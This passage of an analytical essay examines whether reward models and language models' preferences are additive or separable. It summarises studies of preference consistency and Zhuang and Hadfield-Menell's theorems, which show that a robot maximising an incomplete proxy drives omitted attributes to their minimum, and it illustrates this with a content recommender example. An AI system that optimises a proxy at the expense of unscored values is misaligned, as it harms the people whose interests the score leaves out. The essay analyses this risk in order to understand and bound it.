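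Reward models can also learn a separate score for each quality of an answer, such as helpfulness or correctness. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), a network converts the question and answer into a list of numbers, and each quality's score is a different weighted sum of that list. The helpfulness score can therefore reflect whether the answer is correct. If we add up such scores, interactions between qualities may be hidden inside the individual scores, as they were when Broome counted unfairness as part of a person's wellbeing.

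### Language models' own preferences

A language model's own choices may or may not be separable, whatever reward its developers used. Recent studies mostly address the more basic question of whether those choices fit an ordering at all. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven models choices between pairs of outcomes, on subjects such as countries and policies, and fitted one ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a mixture of several orderings fits better, which could explain why a model sometimes prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

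In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied language models' estimates of another person's preferences, such as how much that person would pay for a flight or an apartment. No single utility function could reproduce the estimates of the six models they tested.

These results don't show whether the models' preferences are separable. A ranking that predicts 94% of choices could still violate independence, as the tenant's ranking did even though a sum predicted 27 of 28 pairs. A direct test would be to ask a model the analyst's trade-off questions.

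### Leaving an attribute out

Even if value is additive, a score can leave out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) modelled this problem before rubric rewards became common. In the model, a person cares about several attributes, and value rises with each. This guarantees only weak separability, so the main theorem doesn't assume that value is additive. Resources are limited, so improving some attributes eventually worsens others. A robot keeps increasing a proxy score that depends on only some of the attributes.

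They first prove that if this process settles on an outcome, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower one a little further and use the freed resources to improve the proxy.

Their second theorem gives a condition under which value eventually falls below any level we name, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the condition is that moving far enough in any direction makes the outcome either impossible or worse than that level. One way they describe to meet this condition uses additivity. Value and resource use are both sums over the attributes, every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the value gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

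The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose the levels start at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a total of 16, and the system raises the first two together. The total climbs to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to about 14 at (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the proxy is highest. So a proxy can help at first and do harm later, though the loss in this example is limited because the cap on the squares keeps every total above −21.

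The paper suggests two remedies. The first is to update the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, which in the example would mean changing it at (5, 5, 5, 5). The second is to hold the omitted attributes at their current levels. A proxy that ranks outcomes by their true value at those levels is then perfect, even without separability. With strong separability, the same proxy would still work if the omitted attributes later settled at different levels.

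In the model, harm comes from what the proxy omits, but in the 2026 medical experiment, combining the same criteria differently also changed how much harm training did. The rubric had omissions too, such as a criterion against burying urgent advice in a long answer. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover a missing criterion.

### How much an omission can cost

If value is additive, we can put a limit on the loss. Suppose a proxy P contains the correct subvalue for every attribute except one, whose subvalue always lies between m and M. Let x be the outcome with the highest true value V, and let y be the outcome with the highest proxy score. Since P(y) ≥ P(x),

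V(y) ≥ P(y) + m ≥ P(x) + m ≥ V(x) − (M − m).

So the loss from optimising the proxy is at most the range of the omitted subvalue. If the proxy omits several attributes, the loss is at most the sum of their ranges. This limit is reassuring only if it is small compared with what else is at stake, and it doesn't hold if the proxy also scores the included attributes incorrectly.

Additivity doesn't ensure that there is a limit. Suppose three attributes share 30 units of resources, and a proxy counts log a + log b but omits c. The next table uses base-10 logarithms and compares two additive value functions as the robot shifts resources away from c:

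| c | a and b (each) | log a + log b + log c | log a + log b + c/10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 14.5 | 2.32 | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 14.95 | 1.35 | 2.36 |
| 0.001 | about 15 | −0.65 | 2.35 |

Both functions satisfy strong separability, and the proxy is correct about a and b in both. But the values in the third column fall without limit as c approaches zero, while those in the fourth never fall below 2.35.

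The difference concerns trade-offs, so it doesn't depend on how we measure amounts of value. With the function in the fourth column, making a ten times larger would compensate for losing all 10 units of c. With the sum of three logarithms, a low enough c outweighs any fixed improvement in a and b. The product abc can't fall below zero, but it ranks outcomes the same way as that sum, so it has the same trade-offs.

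Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem doesn't apply when an attribute can fall without limit but its subvalue has a lower bound. We could keep lowering that attribute while holding the others fixed, and each outcome would still be possible, but its value would never fall below a certain level. Independence lets a designer score attributes separately, but whether the designer can safely omit one depends on its subvalue.

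### Scoring overlapping groups

When some attributes interact, a designer can use a sum of overlapping terms, like the job seeker's two terms that both included office days. Such sums, which Bacchus and Grove studied, are an intermediate option between adding up a score for each attribute and assigning a separate value to every combination.

Suppose that, for the model with five terms in its reward, each term is either met or not, and correctness is worth 3 points and the others 1 each. A wrong answer that meets the other four terms scores 4 and beats a correct answer that meets none of them, which scores 3. We could instead pair correctness with each of the other four terms and award points for those terms only when the answer is correct. The wrong answer would then score 0. Scoring the four pairs takes 16 numbers, compared with 10 for a plain sum and 32 for a full table.

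To find the groups, Bacchus and Grove draw a line between two attributes if, with all the others fixed, the person still cares about the joint probabilities of the two, not just the probabilities of each. The utility function then needs one term for each group in which every pair is linked and to which no other attribute can be added without breaking this. Here, the only lines run from correctness to each of the other four attributes, so the groups are the four pairs that include correctness.

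The graph can make the groups larger than necessary. If utility has the form f(x, y) + g(y, z) + h(x, z), every pair interacts, so the graph puts all three attributes in a single term. With ten levels each, that term would need 1,000 numbers, while three tables for the pairs need 300. Bacchus and Grove therefore state a more general condition, generalised additive independence. It requires indifference between any two gambles that give the same probabilities to every combination of levels within each group.

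For outcomes without risk, *Conditionally additive utility representations* (Qin and Rommeswinkel, 2017) gives conditions for a value function of the form f(x, z) + g(y, z). Value must be additive in x and y at each level of z, and ties must also carry over between levels, because otherwise the scales at different levels may not match, as in Gonzales's example with the squared score. Two values of x and two of y, chosen separately at each of two levels of z, give four combinations at each level. If three of the combinations at one level are exactly as good as the corresponding three at the other, the fourth must be exactly as good as its counterpart too.

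The reward that Lv and colleagues tested is a sum over overlapping groups of criteria, because each criterion's term depends on its own score and on the scores of its direct and indirect prerequisites. The groups can be small, since 70% of the criteria with prerequisites had only one direct prerequisite. But someone has to identify the links, and randomly rearranging them made the results slightly worse than those from a plain sum. Two annotators checked 180 of the links and judged 92% to be valid, but they didn't check how many were missing.
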